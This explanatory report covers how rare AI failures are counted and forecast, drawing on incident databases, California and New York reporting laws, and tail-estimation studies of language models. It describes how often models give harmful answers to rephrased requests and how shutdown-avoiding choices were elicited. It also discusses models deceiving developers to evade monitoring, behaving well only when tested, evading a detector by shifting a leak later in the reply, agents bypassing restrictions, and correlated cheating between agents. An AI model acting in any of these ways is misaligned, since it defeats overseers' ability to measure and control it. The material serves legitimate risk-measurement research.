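This goes a little further than the evidence. After the correction, the fraction of Californian sites where shaking exceeded the mapped value is still 7 to 13 percentage points lower than the map implies. Much of this gap could be due to the unusual century on the state's main faults, which makes up most of the 162-year record, rather than to an error in the map. But the Italian stations measured acceleration directly, without conversion, and still recorded far fewer exceedances than the 50-year maps implied. Iervolino and colleagues suggest that missing recordings or the way mapmakers remove aftershocks may be responsible.

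The new result also doesn't rule out another earthquake like Tohoku, because a map can have about the right fraction of exceedances over several centuries and still omit an earthquake whose return period is longer than the record.

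## Records of AI incidents

Most AI incidents in public databases are there because a journalist wrote about them or somebody submitted a report, since no instrument records them automatically as seismometers record earthquakes. The databases therefore resemble the chronicles and newspapers that hydrologists search for old floods.

### The main databases

The best-known record is the AI Incident Database (AIID). Members of the public and specialists submit reports, mostly from the news, and editors review them and group those about the same event into a single incident. The database held 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports on 13 October 2025, according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026). *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) analysed all 1,498 incidents in the database as of 10 June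 2026.

The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to read the AIID's incident reports and rate each incident from 0 to 5 in ten categories, such as physical, financial and privacy harm, with separate ratings for direct, indirect and inferred harm. MIT describes ratings of 4 and above as severe or catastrophic. It reports that the model's ratings match expert consensus about as closely as two experts' ratings match each other, but warns that voluntary reporting biases the sample. On another page about the tracker, MIT gives the number of categories as 13, so figures based on the tracker may not all be comparable.

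The OECD runs a monitor that collects AI incidents automatically. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, left it out of their study of 499 incidents because it lacks manual review and defines an incident more broadly than the AI Incident Database (AIID) does. They also note that the AIID defines an incident as a single event, so it tends to miss harm that builds slowly, such as the declining value of artists' work.

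Automatic collection can produce far larger totals. In *RiskNet*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) used language models to search hundreds of millions of news articles, mainly in English and Chinese. They grouped 264,776 reports into 54,386 incidents, about 36 times as many as the AIID held in June 2026. A count of AI incidents is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the incidents were collected and grouped.

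### What counts as severe

California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, gives numerical thresholds for catastrophic harm. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a single incident passes them if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes property losses of over $1 billion. The incident must also involve a frontier model, which the law defines as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The model must have done at least one of three things:

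- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

This is a workable definition of a severe AI incident. None of the databases sorts incidents by these thresholds, and none of the studies discussed here identifies an incident that meets the full definition. The number of known severe incidents is therefore zero, although nobody appears to have checked every entry.

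The count depends on which kinds of system are included, as well as which harms. The AIID's third entry is the 2018 crash of a Boeing 737 MAX, which killed 189 people after faulty sensor data led automatic flight-control software to push the nose down. The crash far exceeds the threshold for deaths, and the tracker rates its direct physical harm at 4 out of 5, but the software was nothing like a frontier model.

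Because the law's threshold applies to a "single incident", if 60 people died in separate cases after talking to the same chatbot, the law would probably treat them as 60 incidents, none of them severe. Other thresholds are much higher. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI, uses $50 billion as the threshold for a "societal-scale" catastrophe.

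### Why ratings and news coverage are not losses

Without severe incidents to count, an analyst might try to extrapolate from lesser ones, as hydrologists do from ordinary floods. This requires measuring incidents on a common scale, such as deaths or dollars, but the databases mostly record severity ratings and numbers of news reports.

Abraham and colleagues examined 75 autonomous-vehicle incidents from July 2014 to February 2025. Thirty-three were rated negligible, 39 minor and 3 substantial, so 96% were in the two lowest levels. None was rated severe. But the ratings were for impact on national security, which is a poor measure of physical harm. The three substantial incidents involved the navigation app Waze during a wildfire, allegations that Tesla had misrepresented its driver-assistance software, and a Cruise robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian. The list omits the fatal Tesla crash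 of 2016 and the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge this problem and recommend the injury scales used in road safety.

Ratings also give only an order, so adding them up requires choosing weights. Abraham and colleagues gave the four levels weights of 1, 3, 10 and 50, which makes the three substantial incidents 17% of the total. Weights of 1, 10 and 100 for the first three levels would keep the same order but raise that share to 41%, and there is no basis in the ratings for choosing one set over the other.

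For this reason, Giudici and colleagues avoid treating ratings as distances. For direct financial harm, 1,166 of the 1,498 incidents have a rating of 1 and ten have a rating of 5. Those ten might account for a small part of the total loss or nearly all of it. An extreme value curve fitted to the ratings would also tend to have an upper bound near 5, simply because the scale stops there.

Giudici and colleagues' own index measures how unevenly incidents are spread across the rating levels. It ranks environmental harm highest, because nearly every incident has the same low rating for it, and malicious content lowest. This order is almost the reverse of the ranking by direct severity, and they warn that the index does not measure absolute severity.

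Some ratings describe harm that may not have happened, because Li and colleagues coded the worst case when reports did not establish whether anyone had been harmed. For example, when a chatbot persuaded a user to have a dog put down, they treated the user's decision as wrong.

Counts of news reports are even easier to mistake for a measure of loss, because their distribution has a similar tail. In RiskNet, 30% of incidents have one report, the average is about five, and the most-reported incident has 151. The tail roughly follows a power law with an exponent of 2.53. If that exponent describes the probability density, as is usual, the shape parameter is about 0.65, close to the 0.7 for deaths in terrorist attacks. But coverage depends on who was involved and what else was in the news. Autonomous-vehicle incidents in the AIID average 7.5 reports each and incidents involving deepfakes (realistic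 fake images, audio or video) average 3.8, but this doesn't mean the vehicle incidents were twice as harmful.

The grouping method also affects the tail of the incident-size distribution. RiskNet adds a report to an incident only if it matches every report already there. A looser rule that required only one match merged more than 260,000 reports into a single incident. The maximum of 151 reports may also reflect a limit of the method, much as a flood reading at the top of a gauge may reflect the gauge's height. For each report, the software retrieves the 150 closest matches in each of two searches, and the report plus 150 matches makes 151.

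### Incidents per unit of use

The number of recorded AI incidents could rise because AI has become more dangerous, because people use it more or because more incidents are reported. Abraham and colleagues address this ambiguity with methods from public health, where agencies have long worked with incomplete counts of disease. They adjust incident counts for reporting delays, how much AI is used and media attention, then assign each type of incident to a phase, such as "rare occurrence" or "rapid expansion".

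Autonomous vehicles provide a check on this approach, because California requires companies testing them to report collisions within ten days and total autonomous miles every year. From January 2019 to February 2025, the AIID's monthly counts had a correlation of only 0.12 with these collision reports. Allowing for a delay of up to six months raised this to at most 0.20, which could be due to chance. The phases based on the two records agreed in 15% of months, compared with 10% expected by chance. When Cruise suspended its robotaxis in October 2023, its collisions fell almost to zero, but AIID incidents rose because of the news coverage. Abraham and colleagues conclude that interpreting the counts requires experts who know where and how companies use a system.

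The mileage reports also make it possible to calculate a rate. The AIID lists 39 incidents from December 2020 to November 2024, when the vehicles drove 23.4 million autonomous miles in California. That is 1.67 incidents per million miles, although some of the incidents happened outside California. The rate fell slightly over the period, but by too little to rule out chance. Even this much driving is too little to estimate the rate of rare harms well. If the vehicles had driven that distance without a fatal crash, the upper 95% confidence limit on the rate would still be 13 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, roughly ten times the rate for ordinary American driving.

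Forecasts of incident counts have the same weaknesses. For the year from March 2025, Abraham and colleagues forecast 0.8 autonomous-vehicle incidents a month, with a 95% range from −0.9 to 2.5. They acknowledge that a count cannot be negative and that another type of model would suit counts better. But any forecast based on the AIID predicts how many incidents people will record, which depends on journalists and volunteers as well as on AI, and does not estimate how severe those incidents will be.

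Trout and colleagues looked for an AI equivalent of road deaths per mile driven. Their incident index averages AI Incident Database entries on generative and frontier AI, lawsuits, and disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic about misuse and harmful content. Their usage index combines numbers of users, messages, text processed and business spending. From 2023 to 2025, incidents grew by about 100% a year and usage by about 350% a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% over the two years. When they removed one or two data series and recalculated the ratio, it still fell in 44 of 45 versions.

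The size of that fall depends heavily on the data. In Trout and colleagues' only comparison within one company, OpenAI's moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold from 2024 to 2025 while daily messages grew 5.8-fold, so actions and reports per message fell by only about 12%. The AIID's share of the index would also fall relative to use if journalists stopped covering routine failures, and Trout and colleagues suspect that this under-reporting has grown. They describe the result as directional because it covers only three years, and say that it doesn't show the absolute level of risk or the distribution of losses.

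They also argue that the largest losses from single incidents are growing. Their example from 2022 is an Air Canada chatbot that invented a refund policy. By 2025, a Minnesota solar company was suing Google, alleging that false statements in Google's AI search results had cost the company tens of millions of dollars in contracts. Families have also filed wrongful-death suits that could each settle for millions.

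These examples do not show that the tail has become heavier. The largest value in a sample tends to grow with the sample, even if the distribution stays the same. The incident index rose 3.8-fold in two years. With a shape parameter of 0.7, that increase alone would make the largest loss in a typical year about 2.5 times as large. Trout and colleagues' explanation, that people now use AI for more consequential work, is plausible, but testing it would require a list of losses in dollars.

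If both trends are real, the overall danger could still be rising. If incidents per unit of use fell by 80% while the average loss per incident rose tenfold, the loss per unit of use would double.

### When exposure keeps doubling

Rapid growth in use also makes a record with no severe incidents less reassuring. Suppose that exposure doubles every year, from 1 unit in the first year to 2, 4 and then 8, and that no severe incident occurs in those 15 units. By the rule of three, the upper 95% limit is 3/15, or 0.2 severe incidents per unit. Exposure in the fifth year would be 16 units, so the record is compatible with up to 3.2 expected severe incidents in that year.

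The table compares this with the same 15 units spread evenly over the four years. The last row uses Jeffreys's prior and averages over all the rates that remain possible.

| | Exposure doubles yearly | Exposure is constant |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure in the first four years | 15 units | 15 units |
| Exposure in the fifth year | 16 units | 3.75 units |
| Upper limit on expected incidents in the fifth year | 3.2 | 0.75 |
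| Chance of at least one at that limit | 96% | 53% |
| Predictive probability of at least one | 30% | 11% |

A longer record without incidents lowers the estimated risk if exposure is constant, but not if exposure doubles every year. After ten years without an incident at constant exposure, the upper limit for the next year falls to 0.3 and the predictive probability to 5%. When exposure doubles every year, each new year brings slightly more exposure than all the previous years together, so the upper limit never falls below 3 and the predictive probability stays at about 29%, however long the record is.

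AI use has recently grown faster than this. On Trout and colleagues' index, it was about 1 unit in 2023, 4.4 in 2024 and 19.3 in 2025. If no severe incident occurred in those three years, a fourth year of the same growth could still bring up to about ten.

These are upper limits, and the true rate could be far lower. The calculation also assumes that the rate per unit of exposure stays the same. If better safeguards halved that rate every year, they would offset the doubling of exposure, and the limit for the fifth year would be 0.75, as with constant exposure. But a record without severe incidents cannot show whether their rate is halving, so evidence for that would have to come from elsewhere.

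### What the earth-science methods require

Methods for estimating the frequency of rare floods and earthquakes work best when the record meets certain conditions. Few real records meet all of them, but AI incident records fall much further short than flood and earthquake records do.

| Requirement | Rivers and faults | AI incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Known exposure | Years of record | Miles for some vehicles, rough substitutes elsewhere |
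| Complete reporting above a threshold | Perception thresholds set from archives and sediments | Plausible only for very visible harm |
| Independence | Analysts group linked storms | Many products share a model, and agents may influence one another |
| One population | Analysts can separate floods by cause | Fraud, chatbots and vehicles in one list |
| A stable process | Often roughly true for centuries | New models every few months |
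| A physical limit on size | Length of a fault, moisture in the air | None known in general |

Exposure is uncertain partly because nobody knows the right unit. If each query carries its own small risk, analysts should count queries. If the main danger is a hidden flaw in a new model, they should count models. If four independent models have caused no disaster, the upper 95% confidence limit on the chance that the next one will cause one is 53%, however many billions of queries the four answered.

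Reporting is probably more complete for severe incidents than for minor ones, because a disaster that killed 50 people would be widely reported. But it would be recorded as an AI incident only if somebody discovered that AI had contributed to it. A cyberattack by an AI agent could be recorded as an ordinary cyberattack. The perception threshold for AI incidents therefore depends on both how many people were harmed and how visible the AI's role was.

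AI incidents are not independent of one another. Trout and colleagues report that three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, so one fault could affect thousands of products at once. They also recommend modelling failures that emerge when several agents interact. For instance, if agents copy one another, one agent's failure makes others more likely.

Suppose two hypothetical agents each have a 2% chance of cheating on a task. If they act independently, both will cheat 0.04% of the time. If one agent's cheating raises the other's chance to 40%, both will cheat about 0.8% of the time, or 20 times as often. A system in which one agent checks another's work could therefore be much less safe than a calculation that assumes independent failures suggests, just as two pumps with a shared fault are.

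The incidents also come from very different populations. Of the 1,498 in the June 2026 data, 567 involved malicious actors and 314 involved failures or limitations of AI systems. Separating them soon leaves small samples, such as the 75 autonomous-vehicle incidents. The mix has also changed over time. MIT found that the share of incidents involving fraud and manipulation rose every year from 2021 to 2025, while the share due to a lack of capability or robustness fell.

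The process behind the incidents changes quickly too. Trout and colleagues cite estimates that the length of tasks AI agents can complete alone doubles about every four months, or grows eightfold in a year. As with the Space Shuttle, a major change to the system starts a new short record. Even the timing of past changes is hard to establish. Deepfake incidents in the AIID surged in 2023, but after adjusting for media attention and exposure, Abraham and colleagues put the change in March 2022. They measured exposure by the number of users who had bookmarked eight deepfake programs on the code-sharing site GitHub, which is only loosely related to how often people used them.

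No known physical limit rules out very large losses from AI. Engineers can limit a particular system, for example by capping an agent's spending, but a company can remove the cap, and many copies of the agent can each spend up to it. The expected yearly loss from nuclear accidents more than tripled when analysts allowed for an accident ten times worse than Fukushima. An estimate of average losses from AI would depend even more on the assumed maximum, because there are no severe incidents to estimate the tail from.

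### Near misses

Lesser failures are more common than disasters, so they can provide evidence sooner, as precursor events do for nuclear plants. Suppose an AI agent bypasses a restriction during a company's internal test and sends a false report to a public website, whose staff discard it. Nobody is harmed, but the company has learned that the agent can act outside its limits.

Reports can be slow to arrive, even for incidents that reach the news. Abraham and colleagues found that reports in the AIID on autonomous-vehicle incidents appeared an average of 170 days after the event. Some very late reports raise that average, and the curve the researchers fitted to the delays has a median of only about 17 days.

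Reporting delays matter more when use is growing. If exposure doubles steadily every year, the most recent six months contain 29% of all exposure so far. An analyst who finds no incidents in the latest data should leave out the period for which reports have yet to arrive. If that period is the last six months, leaving it out would raise the upper limit on the incident rate from 0.2 to 0.28 per unit of exposure.

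Nuclear engineers use a model of the plant to score precursors. To score the agent's false report in the same way, an analyst would need to know how often similar agents can reach more dangerous systems, how often somebody stops them, and how many copies might do the same thing at once. No incident database contains that information. Without it, analysts can use a list of near misses to find weaknesses that developers should fix, but not to estimate how often a disaster will follow.

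A larger number of near misses does not necessarily mean greater danger. Trout and colleagues warn that companies that invest more in detection find more violations. The public databases probably contain few near misses from companies' internal tests. MIT found that incidents before a system's release made up at most a few percent of the total in any year.

### What reporting laws would add

SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The category is broader than the definition of severe harm above. It also includes:

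- deaths or injuries that result from a loss of control over a model;
- deaths or injuries that result from somebody stealing, changing or gaining unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

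Deception of this kind counts even if nobody is harmed, so the law covers at least one type of precursor, but it would miss many others. For instance, the false report in the example above seems to fall outside the law because nobody was injured and the agent did not deceive its developer.

A count of zero is more informative when it comes from reports that companies are legally required to make than when it comes from newspapers. But the 15-day deadline runs from when the developer discovers the incident, so the law sets no deadline for incidents that nobody has noticed. The law also doesn't require reports about models below the computing threshold, whatever harm they cause, although it encourages developers to report those incidents voluntarily.

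Researchers outside government will see little of the data. California's public-records law does not apply to the reports. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised, aggregated summary each year. If the summary leaves out dates and models, these researchers will not be able to match incidents to how much each model was used.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026). It applies to large frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. The shorter deadline should reduce delays. But a developer may have to report the same incident to both states, and anonymised summaries would make the duplicates hard to remove.

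The European Union's AI Act covers a wider range of products. Abraham and colleagues explain that it requires providers of high-risk and general-purpose systems to monitor them after release and notify regulators of serious incidents. They want the reporting duty to cover all types of incident, with legal protection for companies that disclose near misses. Trout and colleagues propose an anonymous, voluntary database modelled on the one NASA runs for aviation.

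SB 53 does not require developers to report how much people use their models, though California requires companies that test autonomous vehicles to report their mileage. Without usage figures, a regulator could see reported incidents double and not know whether the risk per use had risen or fallen. Monthly totals of queries or hours of agent activity for each model would provide much of the missing information, even if the public saw only rounded numbers.

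Incident reports that are too incomplete to give a rate can still help prevent harm. In the United States, malpractice insurers and anaesthetists pooled confidential claims to find out what had gone wrong, and turned the findings into recommended practices. Trout and colleagues report that deaths under anaesthesia fell from 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s, and that many people regard this work as a major reason. The claims alone could not have shown that improvement, because measuring it also required the number of patients anaesthetised.

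## Tests and risk models for rare AI failures

A developer can run the same AI model millions of times before releasing it, whereas nobody can rerun the Ahr valley's last thousand summers. The developer can also measure how close each run came to failing. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, usually drawing each token at random from probabilities it has calculated. Any query therefore has some probability of producing a bad answer, which the developer can measure even if every answer so far was harmless.

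If a model answers 1,000 test queries without a bad answer, the rule of three gives about 95% confidence that it answers fewer than 3 in 1,000 such queries badly. A model at that limit would still give about 3,000 bad answers in a million queries.

### Forecasting the worst query

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the chance that a query produces a given bad behaviour its elicitation probability, p. A developer can estimate p by sampling many answers to the same query and counting the bad ones. If the behaviour is one fixed answer, a single pass through the model gives its exact probability. They then convert p into a score,

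ψ = −ln(−ln p).

The score spreads out tiny probabilities that would all look like zero on an ordinary scale. It also has no upper limit, so a straight line through the scores never gives a probability above 1.

The forecast takes four steps:

1. Measure p for every test query and convert it to a score.
2. Take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of S, the share of queries that score at least as high.
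3. Fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b, where a is negative.
4. Extend the line to n queries. One query in n scores above −(ln n + b)/a, which converts back into a probability.

This is the peaks-over-threshold method with the shape parameter fixed at zero, applied to scores instead of rainfall.

Suppose a line fitted to 1,000 test queries gives the first two rows below (the numbers are invented). Each tenfold increase in the number of queries then adds 0.41 to the score.

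| Queries | Highest score expected | Chance that the worst query gives a bad answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.63 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | −2.22 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | −1.81 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | −1.41 | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | −1.00 | 1 in 15 |

With one answer per query, only about one in 750 such tests would produce a bad answer. Yet the same line implies about 1.3 bad answers in a million queries and a 74% chance of at least one. Most of this risk comes from hundreds of queries that are each unlikely to produce a bad answer. Jones and colleagues likewise found that the total risk can be high even when no single query is very dangerous.

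They tested the method on requests that models should refuse, using 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. For comparison, they fitted a log-normal distribution to all the test queries. The errors below are in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a forecast was off by a factor of ten.

| | Line through the ten highest scores | Log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
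| Average error for the worst query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Forecasts for the worst query that were too low | 34% | 72% |
| Average error for the share of queries above a set probability | 0.8 | 3.3–4.0 |
| Average error for the chance of any bad answer (1,000 test queries) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The log-normal fit does worse because ordinary queries dominate it, much as ordinary floods dominated the curve for the Ahr.

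The line's forecasts for the worst query came within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 3,000. A developer who relied on a single forecast could not tell whether it was one of the accurate ones.

Jones and colleagues also tested the method on misaligned actions, such as a model avoiding being switched off. They had a language model generate 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that tell a model what role to play, and measured how often each led the model to choose such an action in multiple-choice questions. The method's forecasts for the worst prompt were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the log-normal fit. In the cases that matter most, where no test prompt had made the misaligned choice more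 likely than not, the errors were 14 and 18 points, so the method's advantage was smaller.

### Kinds of query that the test misses

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried the same forecast on real messages to chatbots, all of them marked as toxic. They measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to show a large error, the forecast from 250 messages for 2,050 others was too low by a factor of about 60.

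They trace such errors to three causes. First, chance determines which queries the test includes, and with ten points this makes the forecast slightly too high on average. Second, the tail may curve away from the line. The forecast is then too low if the tail is heavier than the line implies, and too high if it is lighter. Third, a dangerous kind of query may be missing from the test. In one experiment, the most dangerous prompts made up 0.32% of the total. A test of 44 prompts had about a 13% chance of including one, whereas a set of 891 almost always did.

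A line fitted to the common queries can't account for a kind of query missing from the sample, just as we can learn little about rare summer storms from winter floods. The forecasts of Jones and colleagues were less often too low, probably because they generated the queries for each forecast from a single instruction. Such queries vary less than real messages, so a sample is less likely to miss a kind.

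Schwarzer and Niekum's solution is to train the model itself to reduce the forecast's error. They did this by repeatedly splitting a large set of queries into a small test and a larger simulated deployment. In a game where the model had to keep a password secret, the squared error on new passwords fell by a factor of about 60, and the highest probability of a leak also fell.

In a version of this training without safeguards, the forecast improved even though the highest probability of a leak rose from 0.11 to over 0.5. A model could also learn to leak the password later in its reply, where the score would not detect it. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this in 8,064 longer replies from each of several models. The original model leaked the password in 388 of its replies and the retrained one in none.

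### Measuring small probabilities with fewer samples

If many different answers would count as bad, a developer has to sample answers to estimate p, the probability of a bad answer, and this takes a great many samples when failures are rare. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five models trained to refuse them. One of the models, Llama-3.1-8B, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when asked each one once. When asked each one 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

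To reduce the cost, they used importance sampling, a standard method for rare events. They sampled answers from an altered copy of the model that misbehaves more often, then weighted each answer by how much less likely the original model was to give it. Suppose the copy gives bad answers 20% of the time, and each is 2,000 times less likely from the original. Then 500 samples contain about 100 bad answers, each with a weight of 1/2,000, and the estimate is

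(100 × 1/2,000) / 500 = 1 in 10,000.

The original model would probably have given no bad answers in 500 attempts. The method used 10 to 20 times fewer samples to match estimates from 10,000 ordinary ones. It requires access to the model's weights and relies on another model to judge which answers are harmful.

Angell and colleagues had a language model rewrite each request in 25 ways that kept its meaning, and the probability of a harmful answer often shifted by several orders of magnitude. For one request and model, it rose from about 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. The lower figure is too small to check with any feasible number of ordinary samples, but the change shows that testing one wording of a request reveals little about the risk from other wordings.

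They also used 30% of the rewritten requests to forecast the worst of the other 70%, and the forecasts were accurate. Because they split the requests at random, nearly every original request had rewritten versions in both groups. Forecasting the response to an unfamiliar kind of request would be harder.

### Estimates from a model's internals

Importance sampling still has to produce examples of the failure. The Alignment Research Center, a research organisation, hopes to estimate the probability of failures that nobody can find an example of. Its *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) supposes that an output is catastrophic only if it is extreme in 20 respects at once, and that a separate internal feature, active for one input in 100, causes each. If the features are independent, the probability is

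(1/100)^20 = 10^(−40).

If a model fails only when 20 features are active at once, the failure can be too rare to find by sampling, but someone who understood the model's structure could calculate its probability. Like a fault tree, this calculation can go wrong when it misses a shared cause. If a single cause activates all 20 features for one input in a million, the true probability of failure is one in a million.

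Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested early methods on three small language models. They chose tokens that the models produce for between one in a billion and one in 100,000 random inputs. They established the true probabilities with about 4.3 billion runs and allowed each method only about 65,000. Extrapolating from the models' internal activity beat ordinary sampling, but importance sampling beat both.

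Wu and Hilton still saw a reason to pursue the internal approach. Some functions scramble their input so thoroughly that nobody can find an input that gives a particular output, yet the probability of that output is easy to calculate. Similarly, the inputs that trigger a dangerous behaviour might be too hard to find even though the behaviour's probability can be calculated.

In 2025 the center turned to simpler networks and a more modest goal, which *Competing with sampling* describes as estimating a network's average output at least as well as random sampling does. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, achieved this for basic networks with random weights. Their method calculates the averages, variances and higher-order statistics of each layer from those of the layer before, without running any inputs through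 the network. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, it beat sampling by a factor of more than 100 in some cases, and its advantage grew as the event became rarer.

These results are encouraging because sampling fails when events are rare. But they come from networks with random weights, which have learned nothing, and any dangerous behaviour in a real model would come from what it has learned. The method cannot yet estimate how often a deployed language model will fail.

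### How severe the errors are

So far, an answer has counted as either bad or not. Wang (2026), in *ERRORQUAKE*, rated the severity of errors from 0 to 4, where 4 is a confident fabrication, in answers by 21 openly available models to 10,000 factual questions. Wang borrowed a formula from seismology that describes how the number of earthquakes N falls with magnitude m:

log₁₀ N = a − bm.

A small slope b means that severe errors are common relative to mild ones. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B both made errors in 58.6% of their answers, but their slopes were 0.66 and 1.12. With each extra point of severity, the number of errors falls by a factor of 4.5 for the first model and 13 for the second.

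Wang tested whether the slope can be used to predict severe errors from mild ones, as seismologists do with earthquakes. The test fitted slopes to easy questions and used them to predict the number of severe errors on hard ones. The predictions were within a factor of 1.5 for only 4 of the 21 models and too low for the other 17. The slopes for easy and hard questions were similar on average, but hard questions produced more errors at every level of severity. Wang concludes that the slope is "not a cross-regime extrapolator", meaning that a slope fitted under one set of conditions cannot be used to predict the number of severe errors under another.

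The slope also depends on which errors the analyst includes. Among models of the usual design, larger ones had smaller slopes when Wang fitted only the upper tail, but larger slopes when the fit included mild errors. Using severity scores given by language models, Wang fitted DeepSeek-V3.2's slope from 0.5 upward and Ministral-14B's from 2.5 upward, so the two slopes describe different ranges of the scale. The scale ends at 4, so it can't show how much worse than that an error could be, and it doesn't measure the harm an error causes.

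### Risk models built from scenarios

The risk of harm from a bad answer depends on what happens next, which analysts have to estimate. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) surveys ways to do this. An analyst sets out the steps that lead from a hazard to a harm, then estimates the likelihood of each step and the severity of the outcome. Test results can inform some of these estimates. Where there are no data, the analyst asks experts, preferably in a structured way that checks how accurate their past judgements were.

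Touzet and colleagues found that published work on AI rarely completes this process. Most estimates measure only what a model can do, which is an input to a risk model and not a measure of risk. The scenarios tend to cover a single area, such as cyberattacks, and usually leave out part of the chain.

Consider an invented example. Criminals try to use an AI agent to attack a power company 10 times a year. The agent cooperates in 10% of attempts, gets into the company's systems in 5% of those, escapes detection in 20% of those, and causes severe harm in 10% of those. The yearly rate of severe incidents is

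10 × 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.001,

or one in 1,000 years. A developer could measure the agent's cooperation directly and test its hacking skills on simulated networks, but the other three numbers would be largely guesses.

Suppose that each of the five numbers has a 90% range of a factor of three either way. The range for the result depends on whether the errors are independent:

| Errors in the five estimates | 90% range for the return period |
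|---|---|
| Independent | 85 to 12,000 years |
| All in the same direction | 4 to 240,000 years |

Experts who share a general optimism or pessimism about AI will tend to err in the same direction on every step, so the wider range may be closer to the truth. Even with independent errors, the mean yearly rate is about three times the middle estimate, because the high values pull it up. The steps may also be linked, since an agent skilled enough to break into a network, for example, is probably better than average at avoiding detection. Touzet and colleagues criticise existing attempts for overlooking such links.

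A scenario model can still be useful when its total is this uncertain. It shows which estimate contributes most to the uncertainty and how much a new safeguard would change the rate. For example, if better monitoring halved the chance of escaping detection, the rate would halve whatever the other numbers were.

### Rates borrowed from other technologies

Another approach is to place AI in a reference class, a group of technologies with longer records, and use their failure rate. The table applies the failure rates of three technologies discussed earlier to a hypothetical year in which companies release 20 advanced models.

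| Each model is treated as | Failure rate | Chance of at least one disaster that year |
|---|---|---|
| A rocket launch before the Space Shuttle | 1 in 24 | 57% |
| A Space Shuttle flight | 1 in 68 | 26% |
| A nuclear reactor running for a year | 1 in 1,900 | 1% |

The highest estimate is more than 50 times the lowest, and none of them uses data on AI. The choice of unit matters as much as the choice of technology, since an analyst could equally compare a reactor-year with one company or with a million users. The accidents also differ in severity, and most rocket failures harmed nobody. People may choose these technologies because their accidents are famous, which would bias the estimated rate upward, just as studying only rivers that had recently flooded would.

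A reference class is most useful for checking whether a risk estimate is overconfident. For example, anyone who puts the risk from a new AI model at one in a million should be able to explain why the model is so much safer than nuclear reactors were.

### From tests to real use

Forecasts from tests are less accurate when the test queries differ from those that people later send. When Schwarzer and Niekum tested a model only on the mildest kind of prompt and forecast its response to the others, the squared error rose from 3.1 to 13.8. Jones and colleagues suggest drawing test queries from past usage or from a small trial release. This is the most practical remedy and would capture many rare kinds of query that testers don't think of. But past queries don't include attackers' new methods or the new uses that a more capable model makes possible.

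The required extrapolation may also be longer than anyone has tested. The longest that Jones and colleagues checked was about a thousandfold. Starting from a sample of a million real queries, that would reach a billion, which is less than a day's use of language models worldwide. Extrapolating from the same sample to a year at a billion queries a day would require a factor of 365,000.

A model might also behave well only when its input looks like a test. More test queries would not solve this, because they would all measure its behaviour under testing. The Alignment Research Center argues that even a model very good at recognising tests would sometimes mistake one for real use. Its probability of catastrophic behaviour during testing would then be tiny, but still higher than that of a model with no tendency to behave catastrophically outside tests. An accurate enough estimate of this probability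 could tell the two models apart, but nobody can yet make one for a large model.

Each new model needs its own measurements because the shape of the tail is specific to each model. NASA needed years of flights to build a record for a modified shuttle, but a developer can repeat a set of tests for every release. The developer can also compare earlier forecasts with what happened after release to learn how much to trust the next forecast.

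Jones and colleagues propose continuing the measurements after release. The developer would track the highest elicitation probability among real queries, update the line, and forecast how much longer the model can run at low risk. This avoids much of the mismatch between test queries and real ones, but it gives little protection against a failure that is not preceded by a gradual rise in the scores, such as one caused by a new kind of attack.

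Most of these tests also examine a single answer, whereas an agent may take hundreds of actions in a row. Even a bad answer does not necessarily cause a severe incident. Suppose that one query in a million produces a bad answer and a model receives a billion queries a day, so that it gives about 365,000 bad answers a year. If none of them causes a severe incident, then by the rule of three the chance that any given bad answer does so is at most about 1 in 120,000. Tests can therefore measure how often a model fails, and incident records can put an upper limit on how often a failure causes a severe incident. That limit would no longer hold if people began to trust the model with more dangerous work, because the same bad answer could then do more harm.
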